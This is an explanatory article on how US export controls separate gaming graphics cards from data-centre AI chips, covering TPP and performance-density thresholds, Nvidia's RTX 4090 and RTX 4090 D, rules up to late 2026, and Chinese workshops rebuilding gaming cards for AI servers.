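# Gaming graphics cards and other AI-capable consumer chips under limits on AI computing power

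## What consumer chips and AI chips share

A consumer chip is a processor sold mainly for personal devices, such as a gaming graphics card, a phone chip or a laptop chip. A data-centre chip is a processor designed or marketed for servers, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia, which is used mainly for AI. Workstation cards, which are graphics cards for professional desktop computers, fall between these two groups. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the fastest AI chips to China, and some proposals would go further and limit how many advanced chips the world can make. A limit that spares phones and games needs a rule for telling AI chips from other chips. That rule is hard to write because the two kinds of chip do much the same arithmetic, come off the same production lines and are sometimes the same piece of silicon.

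### Graphics and neural networks

A 3-D game represents its world as triangles. For every frame, the graphics processing unit (GPU) works out where each corner of each triangle falls on the screen and then what colour each pixel should have. *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* (Dally, Keckler and Kirk, 2021) traces how Nvidia built chips for this job from 1999 onwards. Placing a corner on the screen involves multiplying a 4×4 grid of numbers (a matrix) by the four numbers that give the corner's position, which takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions. A detailed scene has millions of corners. The calculation for one corner doesn't depend on the result for any other, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can work on many corners at the same time.

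A neural network uses the same kind of calculation on a larger scale. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned values called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. A matrix in a language model can have thousands of rows and columns, and the chip can again compute each entry of the result independently.

Early GPUs had fixed functions, so for years this overlap was of little use. Nvidia made its GPUs programmable in stages from 2001, but scientists who wanted their speed had to express calculations as operations on textures and triangles until 2006, when Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its GPUs. In 2012, developers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off modern deep learning, in two weeks on two GeForce 580 gaming cards. It won that year's ImageNet competition by so wide a margin that researchers in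 computer vision largely gave up designing feature detectors by hand, according to Dally and colleagues. Nvidia also had a separate line, called Tesla, for computing rather than gaming, according to ACM SIGGRAPH's *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI* (2025).

### Tensor cores

An ordinary arithmetic unit in a GPU does one multiplication and one addition per instruction. Each instruction also carries overhead, because the chip has to fetch it, decode it and fetch the numbers it works on. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, units that multiply two small matrices and add a third in a single instruction. The first version used 4×4 matrices. Each of the 16 entries in the result takes four multiplications and four additions, so one instruction covers 64 of each, and the overhead per operation becomes negligible. Dally and colleagues give 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit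 numbers for the first generation with tensor cores, compared with 21.3 trillion for the previous generation.

Later tensor cores gained further speed from shorter numbers. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the operations per second and halves the memory that the weights take up, usually at a small cost in accuracy. (The US export rules correct for this: their speed measure, total processing performance or TPP, multiplies operations per second by bit length.)

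Nvidia first put tensor cores in a data-centre chip and added them to gaming cards a year later. Gaming cards use them for DLSS, a technique in which the card renders a game at low resolution and a neural network fills in the missing pixels. Since 2022 DLSS has also generated whole frames between the rendered ones. In March 2026 Nvidia said that more than 750 games supported DLSS and that version 4.5 used AI to draw 23 of every 24 pixels on the screen. The pixel figure presumably describes the most aggressive setting, but AI is clearly drawing a growing share of the image. The RTX 50 series of gaming cards, released in 2025, added what Nvidia calls neural shaders, which are small neural networks inside the programs that compute how a surface looks.

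Nvidia also reuses features from its data-centre chips in its gaming chips. Its 2022 gaming generation, Ada, has the H100's hardware for 8-bit arithmetic, and the RTX 50 series has the second version of that hardware. A rule that treated any chip with dedicated AI circuits as an AI chip would therefore cover every recent GeForce RTX card. Nvidia could avoid such a rule by removing the tensor cores, but its cards would then run current games noticeably worse.

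### One die, several products

Nvidia designs chips, and a foundry, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC, manufactures them. The foundry prints many copies of a design on a round wafer of silicon and cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. The largest die of the Ada generation, the AD102, measures 608.5 square millimetres and holds 76.3 billion transistors, according to Nvidia's Ada white paper. A standard 300-millimetre wafer fits roughly 90 dies of that size.

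Small manufacturing flaws are common on a die this large. An AD102 consists mostly of 144 near-identical blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, each with 128 ordinary arithmetic units and four tensor cores. If a flaw lands in one block, Nvidia can switch that block off and sell the die in a product specified to have fewer blocks. The industry calls this sorting "binning". A manufacturer may also switch off working blocks so that every copy of a product matches its specification. According to TechPowerUp, a database of graphics cards, Nvidia did this to reach a target count on one AD102 card. Companies often cut a chip's performance during testing and packaging, so the bare die can be faster than the finished chip, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes is relevant to regulators.

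The AD102 went into at least four products:

- The GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card with 128 of the 144 blocks active and 24 GB of memory, went on sale at $1,599.
- The RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card, has 142 active blocks and 48 GB. Tom's Hardware's *$1,599 RTX 4090 Beats $6,800 RTX 6000 Ada in Content Creation* gives both prices in its title.
- The L40, a server card, has the same 142 blocks and 48 GB. Nvidia recommends it for graphics, for inference and for AI training on a single GPU.
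- The L40S is a later server card. FPSBench, another specification database, lists its die as the AD102, and PNY's *NVIDIA L40S*, a retail page, advertises it for training and running large language models.

The RTX 4090, which people buy to play games, and the L40, which companies buy to train language models, start out as the same die. The gaming card is faster on some measures. Nvidia lists 661 trillion operations per second in 8-bit tensor arithmetic for the RTX 4090 and 362 trillion for the L40, though the RTX 4090 can draw up to 450 watts and the L40 only 300. The RTX 4090's memory is also faster. For the extra money, L40 buyers get twice as much memory, with error correction, on a board suited to servers.

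### What gaming cards lack

The L40 is a modest data-centre product. Nvidia's leading AI chips use different dies, and the gap between them and a gaming card is much larger. The table compares the two AD102 cards with the H100 and the Rubin GPU, Nvidia's top data-centre chip in late 2026. The H100 figures come from Nvidia's product page, and the Rubin figures come from its specifications for the Vera Rubin system.

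| | RTX 4090 | L40 | H100 (SXM version) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 24 GB | 48 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.0 TB/s | 0.86 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Fastest link to other GPUs | PCI Express 4, about 64 GB/s | PCI Express 4, about 64 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | NVLink, 3,000 GB/s |
| 8-bit tensor operations per second | 661 trillion | 362 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 17,500 trillion |

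The last row lists "dense" speeds. Nvidia advertises twice the dense speed for the H100, assuming that half the weights are zero, in a pattern that lets the chip skip them.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. Gaming cards use memory chips soldered to the board around the processor. The H100 and Rubin use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor in the same package and are connected to it by far more wires. Interconnect means the links through which chips exchange data. The RTX 4090 connects only through a desktop computer's ordinary PCI Express slot, whereas the H100 also has Nvidia's own link, NVLink. The H100 has about three times the RTX 4090's memory, memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed (as given in the table), but its interconnect is about fourteen times as fast.

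How much each gap matters depends on whether the chips are used for training or inference. Training produces a model by repeatedly running examples through a network, measuring the error and adjusting the weights. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests.

Memory speed often limits inference. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 20 billion 8-bit weights takes up 20 GB, which just fits on an RTX 4090. At 1,008 GB per second, the card can read the weights about 50 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 50 tokens a second. Each token takes only about 40 billion operations, and the tensor cores could in principle handle more than 16,000 tokens a second, so they are idle most of the time. An H100 would reach about 170 tokens a second on the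 same model, almost entirely because its memory is faster. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) likewise lists this token-by-token stage among the jobs that benefit from Rubin's faster memory.

Arithmetic speed matters again when a company serves many users at the same time, because it can read the weights once for a whole batch of requests. The model must also fit in memory. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights needs 70 GB, which is too much for either AD102 card but just fits in the H100's 80 GB. The owner of a smaller card can split the model across several cards or reduce the weights to 4 bits. The largest models need many data-centre chips even for inference.

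Training depends much more on the interconnect than inference does. When several chips train one model, each works on different examples, and they must combine their corrections to the weights before the next step. Suppose two chips train a model with one billion weights, and each correction takes two bytes. Each chip must send 2 GB to the other at every step. Counting one direction only, that takes about 4 milliseconds over the H100's NVLink and about 60 over the RTX 4090's slot. The delay is tolerable with two cards and a small model, particularly if the chips keep computing while the data moves, but it becomes crippling with thousands of chips and hundreds of billions of weights. Dally and colleagues say that Nvidia introduced NVLink to connect chips for training, as training grew from AlexNet's two cards to clusters of several thousand. Training also takes more memory per weight than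 inference, because the chip must hold the corrections and other working values as well as the weights.

The cards also differ in cooling. The L40 and L40S have no fans and rely on the server's fans to push air through the case, which lets eight L40 cards share one machine. A gaming card has its own large cooler and is designed to have a desktop case mostly to itself. This difference affects how many cards fit in a rack, but not what a single card can compute.

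A gaming card can replace a data-centre chip fairly well for running models that fit in its memory, but poorly for training large models.

### The machines that print the chips

Lithography machines print circuits on wafers with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a very short wavelength, 13.5 nanometres. According to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin per second and turns them into a plasma that gives off this light. Gases absorb the light, so it travels through a near-vacuum, and mirrors focus it instead of lenses. The light picks up a pattern from a mask, the mirrors shrink the pattern onto the wafer, and the machine shifts the wafer to print the next copy. A complete chip takes 100 or more rounds of printing, according to ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of EUV machines. Chipmakers print the finest layers with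 EUV and the coarser ones with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. They use EUV for the 7, 5 and 3 nanometre generations of chips, according to ASML's *EUV Lithography Systems*. The AD102 is a 5 nanometre chip and Rubin, according to Hashrate Index, is a 3 nanometre one. The leading processors for phones and laptops belong to the same generations. An EUV cap would limit the number of EUV machines, or how much their owners may use them.

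The machines are an attractive place to set a limit because they are few, come from one supplier, and cost $150 million to $400 million each, according to Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) in *The Lithography Loophole*. The Chinese foundry SMIC has made 7 nanometre chips with DUV machines alone, by exposing the finest layers several times, but Fedasiuk and Torres report that its 5 nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that as few as 20 percent of the chips may work. A cap would also conflict with ASML's plans. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reported that in October 2026 ASML had been preparing to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and perhaps by another 30 percent in 2028, because AI companies want more chips than the existing machines can print.

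An EUV machine prints the same pattern for every AD102 die, whether the die ends up in an RTX 4090 gaming card or an L40S server card. Nvidia determines the product later, when it tests the die, disables some of its blocks and chooses a board to mount it on.

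## The RTX 4090 and the US export rule of October 2023

Export rules apply to finished products, so they classify chips after Nvidia has decided which product each die will become. The US Department of Commerce's rule of October 2022 combined a speed test with an interconnect test, and it didn't cover gaming cards because their interconnect is slow. A year later the department dropped the interconnect test, whose limit Nvidia had found easy to stay under, and needed another way to exempt gaming cards. Both rules cover chips made in Taiwan because the US claims authority over foreign products that depend on American equipment or software.

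### The 2022 rule and the chips built to fit it

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to export a chip to China or Macau if the chip met both of two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be capable of exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and all connections except those to memory.

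These limits fit the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip before the H100. The A100 does 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a speed score of 4,992, and its NVLink connection runs at exactly 600 GB/s. The RTX 4090, which went on sale a few days after the 2022 rule came out, has a higher speed score of 5,285. But its PCI Express slot reaches only about a tenth of the interconnect limit, so Nvidia could sell it freely in China even though the rule had no exemption for gaming cards.

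Nvidia then made two data-centre chips for the Chinese market. The A800 was an A100 with NVLink bandwidth cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, and the H800 was an H100 with NVLink bandwidth cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. Both kept their full speed in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. PCI Express adds 64 GB/s on the A800 and 128 GB/s on the H800, but the total for each chip is still below 600 GB/s.

The cut slowed training only a little. In the earlier example of two chips training a model with one billion weights, each exchange would take about 10 milliseconds on H800s instead of 4 on H100s, and engineers can hide part of that delay. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which came close to the best American models when it was released in December 2024.

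In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, wrote that some chips below the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It removed the interconnect test from the rule, which, as CSET points out, Nvidia had designed around.

A buyer could still avoid the limit by ordering more chips that each scored below 4,800. The agency therefore added a measure called performance density, which, in its words, "prevents the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

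### Total processing performance and performance density

Companies had complained that the 2022 rule's speed measure was ambiguous, partly because the industry has no agreed definition of an "operation". The 2023 rule replaced it with total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The factor of 2 counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations. Data sheets usually count them that way already, so in practice the exporter multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length. The exporter uses only dense speeds and, if a chip works with several bit lengths, takes the highest result.

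Shorter number formats don't raise a chip's TPP. The RTX 4090 does about twice as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, and both speeds give the same TPP.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. According to CSET, the area includes the small memories (caches) on those dies but excludes separate memory stacks and any dies with older, flat transistors, in practice those made before about the 16 nanometre generation. The exporter must calculate both measures at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board. Mounting several small chips on one board therefore doesn't avoid the limits, because their scores are added together.

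The thresholds depend on the data-centre criterion, the test of whether a chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters":

| Designed or marketed for data centres? | TPP | Performance density | Export to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| Yes | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| Yes | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice |
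| Yes | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice |
| No | 4,800 or more | Any | Advance notice |
| No | Below 4,800 | Any | Free |

Data-centre chips that fit none of the first four rows are also unrestricted, unless another control applies. If a chip fits two rows, the stricter one applies.

The H100 does 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. At 16 bits it does 989 trillion, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives almost the same TPP. Some press reports wrongly give half this, about 7,900, which is the 16-bit speed multiplied by 8.

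The RTX 4090's die has 128 active blocks, which hold 512 tensor cores in total. Each tensor core does 512 8-bit operations per clock tick, and the card's listed top speed is 2.52 billion ticks per second. The card can therefore do 660.6 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 5,285. The next table shows the same calculation for other Nvidia products, based on Nvidia's data sheets and the published die sizes.

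| Product | Sold for | Dense 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centres | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 |
| A100 and A800 | Data centres | 624 trillion | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 |
| L40S | Data centres | 733 trillion | 5,864 | 608.5 mm² | 9.6 |
| L40 | Data centres | 362 trillion | 2,896 | 608.5 mm² | 4.8 |
| RTX 4090 | Games | 661 trillion | 5,285 | 608.5 mm² | 8.7 |
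| RTX 4090 D | Games | 588 trillion | 4,707 | 608.5 mm² | 7.7 |
| RTX 4080 | Games | 390 trillion | 3,119 | 379 mm² | 8.2 |
| RTX 4070 | Games | 233 trillion | 1,865 | 294.5 mm² | 6.3 |

The A800 needs a licence under the 2023 rule because it has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the A100. The rule's performance density limit of 5.92 is also just below the A100's density. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 would have a density of 5.92 if its die measured about 811 square millimetres, which is close to the largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

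If Nvidia divided the H100 into eight small chips and sold them on separate boards, each would have a TPP of about 1,980, well below 4,800. Each would still need a licence, because it would have the H100's density of 19.4. If Nvidia cut the H100 into ten pieces instead, each would have a TPP just below 1,600, where density no longer matters. The workaround still works at that size, but the buyer would have to link ten times as many chips over slower connections.

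The density measure also exempts old data-centre chips. The V100, Nvidia's first chip with tensor cores, remained uncontrolled. It has a TPP of 2,000 and a die of 815 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 2.5.

Nvidia soon built a new chip to these limits as well. The H20 for China has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. This time the limits cost Nvidia a good deal. The H20 needs a die as large as the H100's for 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic, so a buyer who wanted to match the arithmetic of one H100 needed almost seven H20s. On the other hand, neither TPP nor density depends on memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which makes it very good at running language models. (In 2025 the government caught the H20 with a limit on memory bandwidth, discussed below with the RTX PRO 5500.)

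### The exemption for chips not meant for data centres

CSET offers a plausible explanation for the 2023 rule's three tests. Officials probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 to cover weaker data-centre chips. That change alone would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards, which they didn't want to restrict. The density test excluded many of the old chips, and the data-centre test excluded most of the gaming cards.

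The Bureau of Industry and Security put this exemption in a note to the control list. It covers chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800. The agency wanted to ensure that its new limits "do not increasingly control certain non-datacenter ICs" (integrated circuits, the legal term for chips). Gaming cards get faster with each generation, so a fixed limit of 1,600 would have covered more of them every two years or so.

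Without its exemption for consumer chips, the October 2023 rule would have covered quite a few gaming cards from the start. Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell the RTX 4070 in China, a mid-range card that cost $599 at launch and has a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,865 and a performance density of 6.3. The next card down, the RTX 4060 Ti, has a TPP of about 1,410 and would not have needed a licence.

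The RTX 4080's export status depends on the data-centre criterion. As a gaming card it has a TPP below 4,800, so Nvidia can sell any number of them to China without notifying the government. If Nvidia put the same chip, running at the same speed, on a server board and marketed it for data centres, it would exceed the limits of 1,600 and 5.92, and the government would normally refuse a licence.

According to CSET, the agency and companies' export lawyers decide whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres by looking at its features and at what its designer says in public, for example in press releases and data sheets. The relevant features are those that only data centres need, such as a socket for a high-bandwidth connection. Interconnect therefore matters again, but only as evidence of a chip's purpose, with no numerical threshold.

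The public had little chance to comment on this beforehand. The agency received 43 comments on the 2022 rule and sorted them into 78 topics, none of which was about gaming chips. That isn't surprising, since the 2022 rule didn't affect them. A few comments came close:

- One commenter wanted an exemption for civilian computers that happen to contain a single restricted chip. The agency refused, because people could then evade the rule by putting chips into computers. A ready-built gaming PC with an RTX 4090 inside therefore gets no better treatment than the card.
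- Another worried that the restrictions on supercomputers could stop someone from shipping an ordinary laptop if it were somehow "used" in one. The agency replied that its definition of a supercomputer was clear enough.
- A third warned against restricting companies "from selling consumer technologies worldwide". The agency answered in general terms that it would keep reviewing the rules.

In the 2023 rule, the agency asked for comments on the exemption. It asked how to cover only chips that raise concerns about training large AI systems, and how to define more precisely which chips are not for data centres.

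### From the RTX 4090 to the RTX 4090 D

The RTX 4090 was the only gaming card on the market that exceeded the threshold of 4,800. When the agency released the rule on 17 October 2023, Nvidia told its investors that the rule would affect the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. The rule was to take effect on 17 November.

On 23 October the government informed Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to data-centre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and Nvidia named the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. This second list omitted the L40 because its TPP is only 2,896, and the RTX 4090 because it is a gaming card. Chinese shops could therefore keep importing the RTX 4090 for another three and a half weeks, while the L40S, a server card built on the same die, already required a licence.

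From 17 November exporters needed the US government's consent to ship the RTX 4090 to China. The restriction was legally milder than the ban described in the press, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. In practice, though, Nvidia withdrew the card from official sale in mainland China. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the exception as a notification requirement for a few high-end gaming chips. It appears in a part of the rule headed "for Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities", but is also open to weaker data-centre chips such as the L40.

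The exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify the agency before the first shipment. The agency and other government departments then have 25 days to review the notice. The exporter receives either a confirmation number, which allows it to ship, or a message that it must apply for a licence. CSET called this an expedited licence and noted that the standard of review was unknown. Exporters therefore could not predict whether a shipment of RTX 4090s would be allowed.

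Nvidia chose to change the card, and on 28 December 2023 it announced the RTX 4090 D for China. The new card had the same 24 GB of memory, memory bandwidth and Chinese list price (12,999 yuan) as the RTX 4090, but Nvidia switched off 14 more of the die's blocks, leaving 114. Its TPP is 456 tensor cores × 512 operations per tick × 2.52 billion clock ticks per second × 8 bits, or 4,707. With 116 blocks the card would have scored 4,789 and still passed, so Nvidia left a small margin.

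Nvidia said that the RTX 4090 D was about 5 percent slower than the RTX 4090 in demanding games. It also loses little in AI work. Its arithmetic is 11 percent slower, but its memory bandwidth, which usually limits speed for a single user, is unchanged. An owner could push the card back above the 4,800 threshold by raising the clock from 2.52 to 2.57 GHz, and gamers routinely make adjustments of that size. But exporters go by the card's specifications, and these require neither a licence nor a notification for the RTX 4090 D.

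In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) corrected and clarified the procedure for cards above the limit. The exporter must now state the chip's TPP and performance density, and supply a data sheet or other document showing what the chip is for and how the company markets it. One notification can cover several shipments to the same customer, up to a stated quantity and value.

The agency also said that the notification requirement applies to customers headquartered in China, wherever they are located. After the original rule, CSET had concluded that an RTX 4090 bound for a British subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, needed no licence. Since April 2024 such a shipment has required a notification. Transfers within China require none, so the first owner of a card that arrived legally can sell it to a server builder without telling the US government, unless a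 separate restriction applies, such as the one on military users.

The same correction set a softer standard for full licence applications under one of the rule's end-use controls. The agency reviews these applications case by case, except that it presumes refusal for data-centre chips in the top category. It described the other chips as less sensitive.

### Does density or the label do the work?

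The 2023 rule has one test based on physics and another based on a company's stated purpose. The physical test is useful because anyone with a data sheet and a die measurement can check it, and relabelling a chip doesn't change the result. It also makes a company use more advanced silicon if it wants to freely export more computing power. A data-centre chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 can be exported freely only if its density is below 3.2, so a chip just under 2,400 needs at least about 750 square millimetres of silicon. When production lines are full, using that much silicon means making fewer other chips.

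Performance density doesn't separate gaming cards from data-centre chips. It mostly reflects how new the production process is and how much of the die consists of tensor cores, and gaming cards use recent processes and have plenty of tensor cores. The RTX 4080, at 8.2, has a higher density than the A100. The RTX 4090 has almost twice the density of the L40, although both use the same die, because Nvidia runs the L40's tensor cores more slowly. If the agency had relied on density alone, it would have restricted the RTX 4070 but not the V100, a server chip.

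For any modern gaming card with a total processing performance between 1,600 and 4,800, whether the rule restricts it depends on whether it is marketed for data centres. Perversely, this makes a company waste silicon if it sells openly to Chinese data centres, but not if it sells to gamers, whatever the cards are later used for. In early 2024, a Chinese buyer could get Nvidia's H20, an unrestricted data-centre chip with a performance density of 2.9, or its RTX 4090 D, a gaming card with a density of 7.7. The gaming card offered more than two and a half times as much arithmetic per square millimetre of silicon.

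For training large models, the label is a defensible rough stand-in for features that TPP doesn't measure, above all fast interconnect. A manufacturer that wants to keep its gaming exemption can't add NVLink to the card or advertise it for server racks. Big customers also want machines that a supplier will support. In 2023 the agency said it was worried about the training of frontier models (the most capable ones), and a few thousand RTX 4080s without fast links between them aren't a good way to train one.

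The defence is weaker for inference, where a single gaming card can be useful by itself. It also assumes that the buyer leaves the card as Nvidia made it. The criterion depends on how Nvidia designed and marketed the card, which does not change when a Chinese company removes the coolers and puts eight of the cards in a server.

The 4,800 limit gives some protection against this, since exporting even a gaming card above it requires advance notice. But the limit applies to each card or board separately. Two RTX 4090 Ds in one desktop computer have a combined TPP of 9,414, yet Nvidia can export both freely.

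The agency seems to have recognized that a label was a weak basis for an exemption. In the same document, it asked companies for technical alternatives and sketched one in which up to 256 AI chips could communicate quickly among themselves but exchange no more than 1 GB/s with anything outside the group. Cryptographic keys in each chip would enforce the limit. Chips locked this way could be removed from the restricted list, because a buyer couldn't join enough of them together to train a very large model. This would have made interconnect bandwidth the dividing line again, with a limit far lower than the 600 GB/s of 2022 and much harder to design around.

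### The rules in December 2026

The 2023 classification is still the basis of the US rules, though the US has since introduced and dropped other rules. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce this rule, which left exporters unsure about older requirements that the rule had moved to another part of the regulations.

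Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the agency clarified on 31 May 2026 that the November 2023 licence requirement still applies to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even when they operate elsewhere. Exporters must still apply for a licence in such cases unless an exception is available (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026). The guidance covers the RTX 4090 because its TPP is above 4,800. The card is eligible for the notification procedure, so the guidance confirms its position as of April 2024. The guidance changes nothing for the RTX 4080 and RTX 4090 D.

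Two larger changes came in 2026, neither aimed at gaming cards. The first, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), relaxed the rules for powerful data-centre chips and has been in force since 15 January. The agency now reviews licence applications for China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Its examples are AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory.

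To qualify for export to China, the chip must already be on sale in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and China may receive no more than half as much of the product as American customers have bought, measured by total TPP. The exporter must also show that the sale won't delay any American orders or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise serve them. The last condition is based on the scarcity of production capacity, and would apply just as well to gaming cards, which use the same capacity.

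Gaming cards with a TPP above 4,800 fit within the policy's numerical limits. The RTX 4090 has a memory bandwidth of 1,008 GB/s, and the agency expressly counts the type of graphics memory that gaming cards use. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card of the following generation, has a TPP of 6,704 and a bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s. The policy is not limited to data-centre chips, so an exporter whose notification had failed could apply for a licence on these terms. Few are likely to do so, because the policy covers only exports from the United States, and a card made in Asia would have to go there for testing before it could be sent to China. The exporter would also have to describe the customer's physical security and list its remote users in China, which makes little sense for a shop selling to gamers.

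The second change, in November 2026, was a restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against Chinese companies using restricted chips over the internet in data centres outside China. A commenter had pointed out this gap after the 2022 rule, and the agency had replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do.

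Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send restricted chips anywhere in the world if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total of 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s), at one data centre or across several that share their work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those on shopping and social media sites. It also tightens the presumptions that foundries must apply to advanced chips, which a later section covers.

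The rule can cover some gaming cards because it defines the restricted chips by their place on the control list. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are on the list because the exemption for chips not meant for data centres stops at 4,800. About 2,270 RTX 4090s, or 1,790 RTX 5090s, would add up to 12 million. The terms of the new control would cover an exporter who knowingly supplied that many to a data centre for Chinese customers, even though Nvidia sells the cards for games.

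The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. By the same reasoning, someone sending RTX 5090s to a local shop in Singapore would need a licence or an exception that covers the card.

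Cards with a TPP below 4,800 are outside the restricted category however many of them a customer buys. Four thousand RTX 4080s have a combined TPP of about 12.5 million, which is more than the new threshold, but none of them is a restricted chip as long as Nvidia designs and markets the card for games.

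## Gaming cards rebuilt and smuggled for AI servers in China

Under the US rules, a card counts as a gaming card because of how Nvidia designed and marketed it. Some Chinese workshops redesign the cards after buying them, moving the die and memory chips to a smaller board that fits a server, and sell the result for AI work. The trade became publicly known in November 2023, when the US rule began to cover the RTX 4090. It has since spread to cards with doubled memory and to the RTX 5090.

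### Why the workshops replace the board

In November 2023 a visitor to one of these factories posted photographs on Tieba, a Chinese forum, showing pallets of RTX 4090s from several brands waiting to be dismantled. According to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*, the workers kept only the AD102 die and the memory chips. The bare boards and coolers went on sale second-hand, sometimes for less than $50.

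An RTX 4090 can run AI software without modification, but it is too bulky for a server. Some versions have coolers so large that the card takes up four expansion slots. The workshops fit a "blower", a cooler with one fan that pushes air along the card and out of the back of the case. This makes the card only two slots wide, so four fit in the space of two large gaming cards, and they heat each other less. Blowers are noisy, which matters to someone playing games at a desk but not in a server room.

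The power socket on many gaming cards is also awkward to reach in a rack, so the new boards move it to the end of the card, as TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* explains. None of these changes makes the chip faster.

The factory in the photographs reportedly received its cards before the US restriction began. If so, it broke no US export rule. It may still have infringed Nvidia's intellectual property, a risk that industry sources warned about, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Companies Reportedly Disassembling NVIDIA Gaming Cards for AI Development* (2024).

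### Doubling the memory

A new board can also hold more memory. By 2024 a Chinese cloud company was renting out RTX 4090 Ds with 48 GB instead of 24, and RTX 4080 Supers with 32 GB instead of 16, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia gaming GPUs modded with 2x VRAM for AI workloads*. The modifications are probably based on Nvidia's workstation cards, according to Notebookcheck's *RTX 4090 D with 48 GB and RTX 4080 Super*. This is plausible because the RTX 6000 Ada has 48 GB and the same die as the RTX 4090 D.

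Many language models need 48 GB of memory, which is more than most games use. A model with 70 billion 4-bit weights takes up 35 GB. It would have to be split across two ordinary RTX 4090s, but it fits on one rebuilt card with room for the working data of each conversation. The card can read 35 GB about 29 times a second, so a single user would get at most 29 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. A model that already fits in 24 GB gains nothing from the extra memory. TweakTown made the same point in 2026 about rebuilt RTX 4080s, whose memory bandwidth is unchanged.

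The rebuilt cards cost more than ordinary gaming cards but much less than Nvidia's own 48 GB card, the RTX 6000 Ada. Around 2024, a 48 GB RTX 4090 D sold for about $2,500 in China and the RTX 6000 Ada for $7,000, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs*. Its later report, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400*, covers a liquid-cooled version. In spring 2025, data centres with spare capacity were selling their 48 GB cards for up to $5,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*.

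| Card | Memory | Price | Source |
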